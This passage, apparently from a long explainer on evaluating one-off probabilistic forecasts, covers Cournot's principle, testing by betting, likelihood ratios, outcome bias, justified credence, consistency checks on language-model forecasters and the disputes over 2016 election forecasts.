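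Dawid concludes that forecasts that have passed suitable tests deserve "some limited confidence". A trader who knew little about the Supreme Court would have been sensible to adopt the 30 percent forecast of someone with a long, calibrated record on similar cases. But the trader would have had equally good reason to adopt 60 percent if an equally successful forecaster had said that instead, so the record could not show that either number was right. The ruling would not have changed the record much either. If 15 of the forecaster's 50 earlier forecasts at 30 percent had come true, the proportion would have risen from 30 percent to just over 31 if the mandate survived, and fallen to just over 29 if it was struck down.

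## What one outcome can show: very small probabilities and rival forecasts

If a trader had given the mandate a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving, most people would have stopped trusting that figure as soon as the Court upheld the mandate, without waiting to see how 999 similar cases turned out. Some mathematicians and statisticians defend this reaction because they think a single outcome can be strong evidence against a forecast that gave it a very low probability.

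### Cournot's principle

The rule behind this reaction is named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist. He wrote in 1843 that it is mathematically possible for a heavy cone to balance on its tip, but physically impossible because the probability is vanishingly small. He thought people could connect probability theory with the world only by ruling out such events. In *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (2006) defines *Cournot's principle* as the rule that a very improbable event won't happen if someone has picked it out beforehand. If it does happen, we should stop relying on the probability model that made it so improbable. According to Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, this is the basic idea of Ronald Fisher's method of testing statistical hypotheses.

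De Finetti argued that no run of coin tosses, however lopsided, can refute a probability of 1/2. Cournot's followers accept the mathematics but add a non-mathematical rule, Cournot's principle, which lets us treat a sufficiently improbable event as one that won't happen. Dawid's practical test for miscalibration relies on much the same rule. But Cournot's principle also covers a single trial, so it can apply to an event that will never recur.

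De Finetti deplored the principle, although Shafer notes that he agreed people should act as if very improbable events won't happen. He considered this a tautology, because giving an event a tiny probability already means being almost sure it won't happen. In his view, the ruling would have greatly surprised the trader who said one in a thousand, but it would not have refuted anything.

### Betting at the forecaster's own odds

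Cournot's principle divides events into those improbable enough to discredit a forecast and those that aren't. *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) instead treats discredit as a matter of degree. A skeptic takes the forecaster's probabilities as prices and bets against them. If the forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance, a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens costs one cent. A skeptic who spends a dollar on these tickets will have 100 dollars if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the forecaster had said 30 percent, the same dollar would become only about 3.3 dollars if the event happened.

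The evidence against a forecast is measured by how many times the skeptic multiplies the money at risk. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 "might merit attention" and that people might consider 100 or 1,000 conclusive. By this standard, the mandate's survival was weak evidence against Intrade's 30 percent.

A large factor is evidence because it would be improbable if the forecaster's probabilities were right. At those probabilities every bet is fair, so a skeptic who starts with a dollar ends with a dollar on average. If she had more than a 1 percent chance of ending with 100 dollars, her average would exceed a dollar. Jean Ville extended this reasoning in 1939 to any series of bets in which the skeptic never risks going bankrupt. *The Game-Theoretic Framework for Probability* (Shafer 2006) gives the result in both directions. The chance of turning one dollar into *C* dollars or more is at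 most 1/*C*, and for any event with probability below 1/*C*, some strategy turns one dollar into *C* if the event happens.

The skeptic can use play money, but she must bet before she knows the outcome. She must also fix the amount at risk from the start. Shafer (2020) warns in *Testing by Betting* that people can make themselves look successful by betting more when they are behind. Suppose she bets a dollar that a fair coin will land heads and doubles her bet after each loss, stopping at her first win or after ten tosses. She will end up a dollar ahead unless all ten tosses land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If she then reports that she turned one dollar into two, she hides that she was prepared to lose 1,023 dollars. She actually multiplied the money at risk by a factor of 1,024/1,023, or almost exactly 1.

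A skeptic can also reinvest her winnings, so the factors from successive bets multiply. If she bets everything on three successive events that the forecaster gave a 30 percent chance each, and all three happen, her $1 becomes about $37. She can choose which forecasts to bet on as she goes, even if one is about rain and the next is about a high temperature.

### The likelihood ratio between rivals

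The skeptic may have a forecast of her own. Suppose her credence in the mandate's survival was 0.6 and she bet against Intrade's 0.3. She could spend 60 cents on tickets for survival, at 30 cents each, and 40 cents on tickets for the opposite ruling, at 70 cents each. She would have 2 dollars if the mandate survived and 57 cents if it didn't.

These amounts are 0.6/0.3 and 0.4/0.7. Each is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability a rival gave to it. Shafer shows that the result of every such bet is a likelihood ratio between the forecast under test and some alternative. When the skeptic bets her whole dollar on the event, the alternative is a forecast of 100 percent, so a factor of 100 against a 1 percent forecast is the ratio of 100 percent to 1 percent.

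Real rival forecasts are usually less extreme. If one forecaster said 30 percent, another said 1 percent and the event happened, the likelihood ratio is 30 to 1 in favor of the first. By Bayes's rule, we multiply our initial odds by this ratio. If we initially thought the two were equally likely to be the better guide, the odds are now 30 to 1 in favor of the first. If the second had a track record good enough to start with odds of 100 to 1 in her favor, those odds would fall to 100 to 30, and we should still trust her more.

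The table gives the skeptic's winnings and the likelihood ratio for several forecasts of an event that happened. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two forecasters' log scores.

| Probability given to the event | Skeptic's dollar becomes | Likelihood ratio in favor of a rival who said 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 |
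| 0.1% | 1,000 | 300 |

One outcome can separate a forecast of 30 percent from one of 1 percent, but it barely separates 30 percent from 20. Even between 30 percent and 1 percent, the outcome is strong evidence only if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the outcome favors the 1 percent forecast by only 0.99/0.7, or about 1.4 to 1.

A likelihood ratio ranks two forecasts without showing that either is good. The event that favored 30 percent over 1 percent by 30 to 1 also favors 99 percent over 30 percent by 3.3 to 1, even if the person who said 99 was guessing. The better of two forecasts may still be very poor. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1 percent and another gave it 0.1 percent, the ratio favors the first by 10 to 1, but a skeptic who bet on the event at the first forecaster's odds would have multiplied her money by 100. Shafer adds in *On Testing by Imaginary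 Betting* that a skeptic who wins a large multiple betting against each of several forecasters of the same event discredits them all.

### Interpreting only small probabilities

The statisticians Harry Crane and Ryan Martin have applied Cournot's principle to the American presidential election of 2016, which Donald Trump won although the leading forecasters favored Hillary Clinton. Crane and Martin (2017), in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, do not call those forecasts wrong. They call them "ineffective", and they think critics should judge an analysis by principles that anyone could have applied before the votes came in. They propose three:

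- The data must be relevant. Polls are a good guide to an election only if the people who answer them resemble the electorate and tell the truth.
- The model must be sound, which means that it allows for the ways in which the data can vary. Some forecasters said afterwards that the polls had been off. Crane and Martin compare this to a physicist blaming an electron, since understanding the polls was the forecasters' job.
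- The prediction must be valid, so that anyone who accepts the model can see what justifies the conclusion. Nate Silver wrote that Clinton would "probably" win when he gave her about 83 percent, and "most likely" when he gave her 72. Crane and Martin object that he never explained how he got from the numbers to the words.

Under this proposal, forecasters satisfy the third principle by interpreting only small probabilities. A forecaster chooses a threshold, such as 5 percent, and rules out any candidate whose probability is no higher than that. If two candidates remain, the forecaster declines to choose between them. The final 2016 forecasts gave Clinton 72 percent at Silver's FiveThirtyEight, 91 at the New York Times, 98 at the Huffington Post and 99 at the Princeton Election Consortium. With a 5 percent threshold, the first two would have ruled out nobody and the other two would have wrongly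 ruled out Trump.

With two candidates, a forecaster who follows this method can rule out at most one, and only if the model gives that candidate a 5 percent chance or less of winning. The prediction therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, according to the model. But this limit holds only if the model is sound, and the two forecasts that ruled out Trump show that it offers little assurance otherwise.

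Crane and Martin therefore suggest considering every reasonable model and giving each candidate the highest probability that any of those models supports, which they call the candidate's *plausibility*. They imagine a poll of 1,000 people in which 475 support Clinton, 425 support Trump and 100 don't respond. A simple model that ignores the 100 gives Trump a 43 percent chance of winning. If all 100 secretly support Trump, his chance rises to 56 percent, and if they all support Clinton, hers is 68 percent. These two plausibilities add up to more than 100 percent because they come from different models. A forecaster should rule out a candidate only if that candidate's plausibility is below the threshold. The limit on mistakes then holds as long as at least one of the models is sound.

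This method is safe partly because it commits forecasters to so little. Someone who gives each candidate 50 percent never rules anyone out, so can never be mistaken, and Crane and Martin admit that their guarantee is trivial in that case. The method also treats forecasts of 72 and 91 percent for Clinton alike, although Trump's victory is evidence for the first over the second by a ratio of 28 to 9. Still, it answers a question that Crane and Martin say puzzled many people, which is whether Silver could ever have been wrong if he was right when his favorites won in 2008 and 2012 and also when his favorite lost in 2016. By their method, he would have been wrong in 2016 if he had given Trump a 1 percent chance.

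### The lottery objection

The mathematician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms call Cournot's principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy" (quoted in Shafer 2024, *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*). Critics often point to lotteries. If ten million people each hold one ticket, each has only one chance in ten million of winning, but somebody has to win, so the result is no reason to conclude that the draw was unfair.

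Defenders reply that the critic must name the event in advance. If someone picks one ticket before the draw and that ticket wins, we have good reason to suspect cheating. Normally, we single out the winning ticket only because it won.

This condition may be too strict. Gurevich and Passmore imagine that the president of a state lottery is accused of fraud after his wife, who bought three of the ten million tickets, wins the main prize. He protests that a stranger with three tickets would have had the same small chance and nobody would have complained. No one had named his wife beforehand, but people could easily have given the description "the president's wife wins" without knowing the result. Gurevich and Passmore therefore require only that the event be specified independently of the outcome, and they take a very short description as a sign of that independence.

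Their real example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey who drew lots to decide which party got the top line on the ballot. By 1985, Democrats had won 40 of his 41 drawings. If the drawings were fair, the chance of at least 40 Democratic wins was about 1 in 52 billion. Any particular jumbled sequence of 41 results would have been even less probable, but nobody could have described it without listing every result.

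Likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. If the president rigged the lottery for his wife, she was nearly certain to win, so her win favors rigging over a fair draw by more than three million to one. A stranger's win would favor "he rigged it for this stranger" by just as much. But before the draw there was far more reason to suspect him of helping his wife than of helping any particular stranger, so the final odds of rigging are much higher in her case.

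Forecasts of one-off events usually pass the first test, because a forecaster who gives the mandate a 1 percent chance has already named the event. But critics may choose which forecast to complain about after they know the outcomes.

### Counting all the bets

Someone who gives 100 independent events a 1 percent chance each will probably see at least one of them happen, even if every forecast is sound. A critic who mentions only that event can claim to have turned a 1 dollar bet into 100 dollars. But a critic who could have singled out any of the 100 events should count a dollar bet on each. If one event happens, the critic has spent 100 dollars and received 100. Shafer applies the same reasoning to a scientist who tests 20 chemicals and finds one effect that had a 5 percent chance of arising by luck. Counting a dollar bet on each test, she has spent 20 dollars by the time she collects 20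 on the last one.

A skeptic with a specific suspicion can do better than this. Suppose she thinks that events the forecaster puts at 1 percent happen 5 percent of the time. She starts with one dollar and bets on each forecast in turn, dividing her money according to her own probabilities and betting at the forecaster's odds. Each event that happens multiplies her money by 5, and each that doesn't multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. After 100 forecasts she will have about 8 cents if one event happened and about 62 dollars if five did. Her final sum reflects every forecast, so she can't mislead anyone by pointing to a single miss.

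Critics also need to be careful when they choose a rival forecast for comparison, because after an upset they can usually find somebody who gave it 95 percent. If a thousand people made forecasts, the success of the best one is weak evidence of insight unless there was a reason to single out that person beforehand.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Even when critics name the event and count their bets, someone has to decide how small a probability must be before it can discredit a forecast. In a book published in 1713, Jacob Bernoulli said magistrates should decide whether practical certainty required a probability of 99/100 or 999/1000. Shafer reports that the Comte de Buffon chose 9,999/10,000, and that the mathematician Émile Borel thought people could ignore a probability of one in a million in everyday life, but that it had to be far smaller at the scale of the cosmos. Crane and Martin's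 threshold of 5 percent is just as arbitrary, and with a threshold of 10 percent, the New York Times forecast would also have ruled out Trump.

Betting factors avoid a sharp cutoff, but people still have to judge how impressive a factor is. In his piece on imaginary betting, Shafer says the judgment depends partly on who is betting, and that cautious bets based on expertise are more persuasive than careless ones based on "magical thinking".

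Another old objection is that very improbable events do sometimes happen. If someone rejects every forecast that gave 1 percent to an event that then happened, they will reject about 1 percent of the forecasts for which that figure was right. These can make up much more than 1 percent of the rejected forecasts. Suppose the figure was right in 900 of 1,000 such forecasts, and should have been 30 percent in the other 100. About 9 events will happen in the first group and 30 in the second, so nearly a quarter of the rejected forecasts will have been right. When an event given a 1 percent probability happens, it therefore doesn't follow that there is a 99 percent chance the forecast was wrong.

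Forecasters can also protect themselves by avoiding extreme numbers. If a forecaster never goes below 10 percent or above 90, a skeptic who bets a dollar at the forecaster's odds can end up with at most 10 dollars from a single outcome, however much the forecaster knew and left out. Similarly, the mandate ruling is only weak evidence that Intrade's traders should have said 70 percent instead of 30, because it favors 70 by only 7 to 3. A critic who thinks they should have said 70 would have to argue mainly from what the traders could have learned from the oral arguments.

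## Judging a forecast by its reasoning

A critic who uses the oral arguments to claim that Intrade's traders should have said 70 percent doesn't need to know how the Court ruled. On her view, a forecast is right if the evidence available at the time supported that probability, whatever happened next.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the view with a fencing bout. A fencer predicts victory, loses fourteen touches in a row, and wins only because the opponent is disqualified for brutality. According to the post, the prediction was not accurate. One commenter adds that someone who had bet on this fencer could collect the winnings and still feel they had backed the wrong athlete, because the fourteen lost touches are better evidence of the fencer's chances than the win is. Another commenter says that what matters is "the probability you should have had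 at the time of the prediction".

"The evidence then available" can mean what the forecaster knew or what she could have found out with a reasonable search. The first commenter uses the former to judge how well people weighed the evidence and the latter to judge their diligence. A trader who never read the transcript of the oral arguments may have given a sensible probability based on what he knew, and still be at fault for not reading it. But the commenter thinks it is never fair to compare people with a being who knows the future. Joyce's measure of accuracy makes that comparison, since it treats a credence of 1 in the mandate's survival as ideal.

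### Checks that need no outcome

A reviewer can check at least five things before anyone knows what will happen:

- *Coherence with the forecaster's other numbers.* Someone who gives the mandate a 30 percent chance of surviving and an 80 percent chance of being struck down has made a mistake somewhere.
- *Base rates.* A base rate is the frequency of an event in some reference class. One of the forecasters interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* begins with a historical base rate and adjusts it for present circumstances. Another builds a baseline from past data and then asks why it might be wrong.
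- *Evidence left out.* HuffPost's complaint that traders had ignored clues in the oral arguments was of this kind.
- *Independence assumed without a reason.* Forecasters often multiply probabilities as if one event had no bearing on another.
- *Model error.* A probability calculated from a model is too confident if it leaves no room for the model being wrong.

Crane and Martin's demands for relevant data and a sound model overlap with several of these checks.

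The last two matter most when a forecaster combines several probabilities into a very small one. Suppose a factory has two safeguards, each of which fails 10 percent of the time, and an accident happens only if both fail at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of an accident is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Otherwise, we have to multiply the first safeguard's 10 percent by the chance that the second fails *when the first has failed*. If both safeguards run on one power supply and fail only when it does, the second is certain to fail when the first does, so the chance of an accident is 10 percent. It can't be higher than that, because the safeguards can't fail together more often than either one fails.

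Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a power cut disables both safeguards 5 percent of the time, and each also fails for reasons of its own, so that each fails 10 percent of the time in total. The chance that both fail is then 5 percent from power cuts plus about 0.3 percent from coincidence.

A forecaster who doesn't know how the factory is wired should allow for that uncertainty. If she is 80 percent sure that the failures are independent, and thinks that otherwise they all share a single cause, her forecast should be 0.8 × 1 percent plus 0.2 × 10 percent, or 2.8 percent. That is nearly three times the 1 percent she would get by assuming independence, even though she thinks independence is much more likely.

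If 10 percent was the right figure and she said 1 percent, the outcome would probably not reveal her mistake. Nine times out of ten there would be no accident, and that result would favor her 1 percent over a rival's 10 percent by a ratio of 1.1 to 1. An engineer with a wiring diagram could find the mistake before the factory opened. Questions about shared causes also arise for polling errors in neighboring states and for the steps in an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe.

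Checking for coherence would not have caught this mistake either. If each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, any probability of joint failure from 0 to 10 percent is consistent with the laws of probability. A reviewer who looked only at the numbers could reject a forecast of 15 percent, but she would have to ask how the forecaster arrived at 1 percent in order to criticize it.

### Consistency tests for AI forecasters

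Coherence is the easiest of the five checks to automate, and researchers have used it to grade language model forecasters. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) put groups of logically related questions to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking each question separately. They tested the answers against ten rules. Under one rule, the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, must equal the probability of both. They measured each violation by the profit that someone betting against the model could guarantee. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving the Democrats and the Republicans chances of winning the presidency that add up to 110 percent.

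Paleka and colleagues used questions whose outcomes were known by the end of August 2024, so they could also calculate the models' Brier scores. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9 for some rules, including the one about A and B (1 would be a perfect match), but weak for others.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found a similar pattern in 15 models that forecast daily stock returns. One model gave a 40 percent chance that a stock's return would fall in a range just below zero, 38.33 percent that it would fall in an equal range just above zero, and 81.67 percent that it would fall in either. At those prices, a bettor could buy tickets paying a dollar on each of the two narrow ranges for 78.33 cents in total and sell one on the combined range for 81.67 cents, gaining more than 3 cents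 whatever the stock did. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked averaged about 0.2 cents for the most coherent model and 20 cents for the least, while the models' mean Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Even so, the models ranked in nearly the same order by coherence as by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91.

These correlations help a user choose between models before outcomes are available, but coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150 percent would be perfectly coherent. *Probability Contracts* (2026) addresses this problem by testing models on cases whose correct probabilities can be calculated exactly, which can reveal an error that all of a model's answers share.

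Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts on related questions until they agreed. The adjusted forecasts followed the consistency rules that the program enforced more closely, but they did no better on other consistency rules and were no more accurate. Training a model for accuracy does seem to improve its consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained on the outcomes of their forecasts also became more consistent, though nobody had trained them for consistency.

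We also can't tell from an inconsistency alone which number to change. Suppose a forecaster gives a politician a 40 percent chance of becoming her party's nominee and a 50 percent chance of both becoming the nominee and winning the presidency. At least one figure must be wrong. Changing both to 45 percent would improve the total Brier score whatever happened. But if the 40 percent came from careful research and the 50 percent was a hasty guess, the change would make a good forecast worse to improve a bad one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes this as "stealing" strength from one forecast for another, and recommends comparing the evidence and reasoning behind each before adjusting either.

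### What makes a credence justified

Philosophers have tried to say when the reasoning behind a credence is good enough. In *What is justified credence?* (2018), Pettigrew describes two people who are both 90 percent confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira remembers that about nine in ten days like today have been followed by sunshine, while Halim is confident only because he likes the sun. Their forecasts will be equally close to the outcome, but only Aafira's seems justified.

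Weng Hong Tang explains the difference by the *ground* of each credence, meaning the considerations the person actually relied on. A credence of 0.9 in sunshine is justified if the objective probability of sunshine, given that someone has that ground, is about 0.9. Tang understands this probability as a hypothetical frequency, which is how often claims of this kind would be true when people had grounds of this kind. Aafira's credence is justified because sunshine follows observations like hers about nine times in ten. Halim relied on wishes, so his credence is unjustified unless about nine days in ten are sunny where he lives.

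This first version is too generous to people who ignore some of what they know. Imagine an urn with 50 white and 50 black balls, numbered 1 to 100. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white, but considers only the number and gives a 50 percent chance that it is white. That figure matches the frequency of white balls given the evidence she used, but given everything she saw, she should be almost certain that the ball is white.

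Tang's solution was to require that the credence also match the frequency for any fuller ground the person has. Pettigrew objects that this treats similar people differently. Suppose one person learns that a fair die has landed on 2 or 3. Another learns the same thing in two steps, first that the number is less than 4 and then that it is more than 1. Both ignore these clues and give an even number a 50 percent chance only because the die is fair. Only the second person violates Tang's amended rule, because "less than 4" alone makes the chance of an even number one in three.

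Pettigrew prefers to give two verdicts. A credence is *doxastically justified* if it fits the ground the person relied on, and *propositionally justified* if it fits the fullest ground the person has. The 50 percent credence for ball 73 is doxastically but not propositionally justified. The reverse is true when wishful thinking leads a forecaster to the number her evidence supports.

Jeff Dunn starts from the process that produces a credence rather than from the credence's ground. He calls a process reliable if it is well calibrated, counting both the credences it actually produces and those it would produce in similar possible situations. But any credence could come from many different processes. If I see a red cloth on my desk and become confident that it is there, my process may be to trust my eyes in any light, or to trust them only in good light, and the second is better calibrated.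 Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding which process to assess the *generality problem*. Pettigrew adapts Juan Comesaña's solution, which is to define the process by the ground on which the person relied. A credence then meets Dunn's standard exactly when it meets Tang's.

Pettigrew asks why it matters whether a credence matches this frequency rather than some other quantity, such as the proportion of people with the same ground who agree. He answers that matching the frequency promotes accuracy. He calls a credence justified if no other credence has higher expected accuracy, calculated with the objective probabilities for the person's ground. If the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, the credence equal to the objective probability has the highest expected accuracy. He therefore approves the same credences as Tang and Dunn, but also gives a reason to value them.

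On all three accounts, Intrade's 30 percent was justified if mandates like this one would survive about 30 percent of the time when people had grounds like the traders'. The accounts avoid pooling court rulings with storms, but they make judging a forecast by its reasoning depend on frequencies, which it had seemed to do without. They also bring back the reference class problem, because someone has to decide how broadly to describe the traders' grounds, and that determines which other cases count as similar. Pettigrew admits that saying what the objective probabilities are is a substantial problem, and he leaves it aside.

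A defender of evidential probability could reply that evidence can support a claim to some degree without any frequency, real or hypothetical. For the coin with either two heads or two tails, the answer of one half seems to follow from the description alone. But persuading a doubtful trader that the evidence about the mandate supported 30 percent and not 40 will probably require mentioning how often similar evidence has misled people before.

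### How outcomes distort the verdict

A reviewer who knows the outcome may find it hard to judge only the reasoning, even if she means to. *Outcome bias* is rating a judgment by how things turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by giving people all the relevant information the decision maker had, so that the outcome added no relevant information.

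In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but killed 8 percent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, good outcomes raised the ratings by an average of 0.70. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, although they too had rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

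Another experiment, which used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, made it very unlikely that the students thought the physician knew something they didn't. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings for choosing the certain $200 also depended on how the gamble would have turned out, averaging 15.1 if it would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

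*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could try to be consistent with an earlier answer. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The effect also appeared among the 44 people who said that outcomes should probably or definitely not count, whose average ratings were 1.71 and 0.96. Most participants, however, thought they *should* take the outcome into account, so unlike Baron and Hershey's students, they were not breaking their own rule.

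They may have been applying a rule that is often sensible. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is useful evidence when we don't know what the decision maker knew. If a space shuttle explodes and we know nothing else, we can reasonably suspect a bad decision. We can also learn about the odds in similar cases from an outcome, just as we learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it. But it is a mistake to keep counting the outcome as evidence when we already know both the odds and what the decision maker knew.

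These experiments concern decisions in which the probabilities were given. The bias could well be worse for forecasts, because the probability itself is then in dispute. Baron and Hershey describe an earlier experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew how a story ended overestimated the probability that people who didn't know would have given that ending. After the mandate survived, Roberts's questions about taxes may have looked like a much clearer clue than they had that morning. Tetlock and Mellers note that critics blame intelligence agencies for both false alarms and missed threats, even though many of the events may have been impossible to predict. A reviewer can avoid some of this bias by recording her opinion of the reasoning before she knows the outcome.

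### Whether good reasons go with good forecasts

If judging a forecast's reasoning is worthwhile, people who reason well by the reviewer's standards should also tend to forecast well. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) tested this on explanations that people wrote in forecasting tournaments run for the American intelligence agencies. One question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017, a step toward a base rate.

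Karvetski and colleagues used software to detect signs of base rates in forecasters' written explanations and to score how far each writer weighed opposing views. They averaged these scores for each forecaster and compared them with the forecaster's accuracy. Among 485 people who wrote 27,507 explanations in the 2019 tournament, the correlation with accuracy was 0.18 for base rates and 0.20 for weighing opposing views. In an earlier tournament, with 69,263 forecasts, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. Explanation length also correlated with accuracy, but less strongly.

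A correlation of 0.32 means that the use of base rates accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. A reader can therefore learn a little about a forecaster's likely overall accuracy from their explanations. We can't infer from these averages whether the 2017 launch was a better guide than Kim's feelings in this case, and Karvetski and colleagues allow that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes produce a better forecast than a crude base rate. They also rely partly on track records in recommending base rates, since they judge whether a habit is good reasoning by whether people who have it get better scores.

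*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when forecasters know that others will judge their reasoning. The researchers gave 1,850 people the same training and randomly divided them into three groups for a ten-month tournament with 137 questions. They judged one group only on accuracy, one only on process, and one on both equally. Half of the process score came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the training.

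Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. The group judged on accuracy did best, scoring 0.277, while the mixed group scored 0.297 and the group judged on process scored 0.330. The gap between the accuracy and process groups was larger on questions asked later in the tournament. The difference was much smaller for individual forecasters.

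The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6 percent of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2 percent for the accuracy group's explanations. These changes improved accuracy 85 percent of the time, and the average improvement was about the same for both groups' explanations.

This is a problem for anyone who would replace outcomes with a checklist, since people who know the checklist can add links and updates without thinking any better. But Chang and colleagues also found that in every group, those who reported using the training more were more accurate. Members of the accuracy group learned from the outcomes of more than a hundred questions within a year, an advantage that forecasters of one-off events often lack. Someone who forecasts an event decades away gets no such feedback, and until the outcome is known, judging her reasoning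 may be the only option.

### Ruling out bad forecasts

Misleading evidence leads people to false conclusions even when they reason well, as may have happened over Iraq's weapons. Defenders of judging forecasts by their reasoning accept this, and say a forecast can be reasonable even if it misses. This is fair to the forecaster but little comfort to those who relied on her. She still has to learn from outcomes, because only they can reveal that a certain kind of intelligence report keeps turning out false and supports less confidence than the agencies thought.

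Experts also disagree about what good reasoning is. Two careful people can choose different reference classes, or give different weight to a justice's tone of voice, without either necessarily making a mistake that the other can point out. Studies like Karvetski and colleagues' can settle some of these disputes, but only for habits that many forecasters share and for questions with known outcomes.

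Forecasters may also choose a number first and invent the reasons later. In one year of the earlier tournament, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a base rate. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.29 with what the software found in their explanations, and predicted accuracy less well than the software's findings did (0.15 against 0.33). The explanations may reflect forecasters' thinking better than the ticked boxes, but they could also have been written as an afterthought. Pettigrew's two verdicts help here. If the stated reasons weren't the real ones, we can't credit the forecaster with reasoning well, but we can still ask whether her evidence supports her number.

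Despite these objections, a reviewer can reject forecasts that are clearly bad. In the factory example, she can reject 15 percent because it contradicts the 10 percent failure rate of each safeguard. She can reject 1 percent if the forecaster multiplied the two failure rates without noticing that both safeguards used the same power supply. If she doesn't know how often the power fails, she may have no way to choose between 4 percent and 7 percent.

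Judging the mandate forecasts by their reasoning leads to a similar result. Measures of closeness gave no grounds for criticizing the person who said 99 percent because he wanted the law to survive. His reasoning does, since nothing he knew supported so much confidence, and the Court's decision to uphold the law doesn't change that. A trader who said 30 percent after reading the transcript and one who said 45 may both have had good reasons. If so, a reviewer could have asked each to explain the difference but might have had to accept both numbers.

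## Disputes over election forecasts from 2016 to 2026

American election forecasters have to defend their reasoning after the winner is known. Most start from polling averages and estimate how far polls tend to miss. They then simulate the election thousands of times, varying the polling error, and report the share of simulations each candidate wins. Much of the argument after the elections of 2016, 2024 and 2026 was about how large a polling error they should have allowed for.

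### Clinton's chances in 2016

The final forecasts of Hillary Clinton's chance of beating Donald Trump ranged from 72 percent at Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight to 99 percent at the Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang. The Independent reported the figure in FiveThirtyEight's last update as 71.4 percent.

Accounts differ on the probability the New York Times gave Clinton of winning the 2016 election. Crane and Martin use 91 percent in their calculations but mention 85 percent elsewhere in their paper. The New York Times (2016) gave 85 percent on its Election Day forecast page and said there would be no more updates, so 85 percent was its final figure. With a threshold of 10 percent, Crane and Martin's method would have ruled out a Trump win if the forecast for Clinton was 91 percent, but not if it was 85 percent.

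The table also includes the political scientist Drew Linzer, who gave Clinton about an 88 percent chance on his site Votamatic. The scores and likelihood ratios are calculated using Trump's victory as the outcome.

| Forecaster | Chance for Clinton | Brier score | Log score | Likelihood ratio in favor of FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 72% | 0.52 | 1.27 | 1 |
| New York Times | 85% | 0.72 | 1.90 | 1.9 |
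| Votamatic | 88% | 0.77 | 2.12 | 2.3 |
| Huffington Post | 98% | 0.96 | 3.91 | 14 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 28 |

All five forecasts scored worse than an uninformed guess of 50 percent, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25. Judged by closeness to the outcome, FiveThirtyEight's forecast was poor, and its rivals' were worse. The result was strong evidence for 72 percent over 99 percent, with a likelihood ratio of 28 to 1, but weak evidence for 72 percent over 85 percent.

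### Failed forecasts, a good forecast or bad polls

The harshest critics said that everyone who had favored Clinton was wrong. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016), only Trump had forecast the result correctly. This is the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy, which treats forecasts of 72 and 99 percent for Clinton as the same mistake. It also gives Trump credit for predicting his own victory, which candidates usually do. FiveThirtyEight reported that his campaign had put his chances at 30 percent, almost the same as Silver's figure.

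In Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*, Linzer wrote, "My forecast was wrong." He had a better reason to say so than Clinton's loss alone, because he had also predicted quantities, and the error in those can be measured. His best guess was that Clinton would win 323 electoral votes, but she carried states worth 232. Trump's state margins were on average 5 points better than Linzer's polling averages had indicated.

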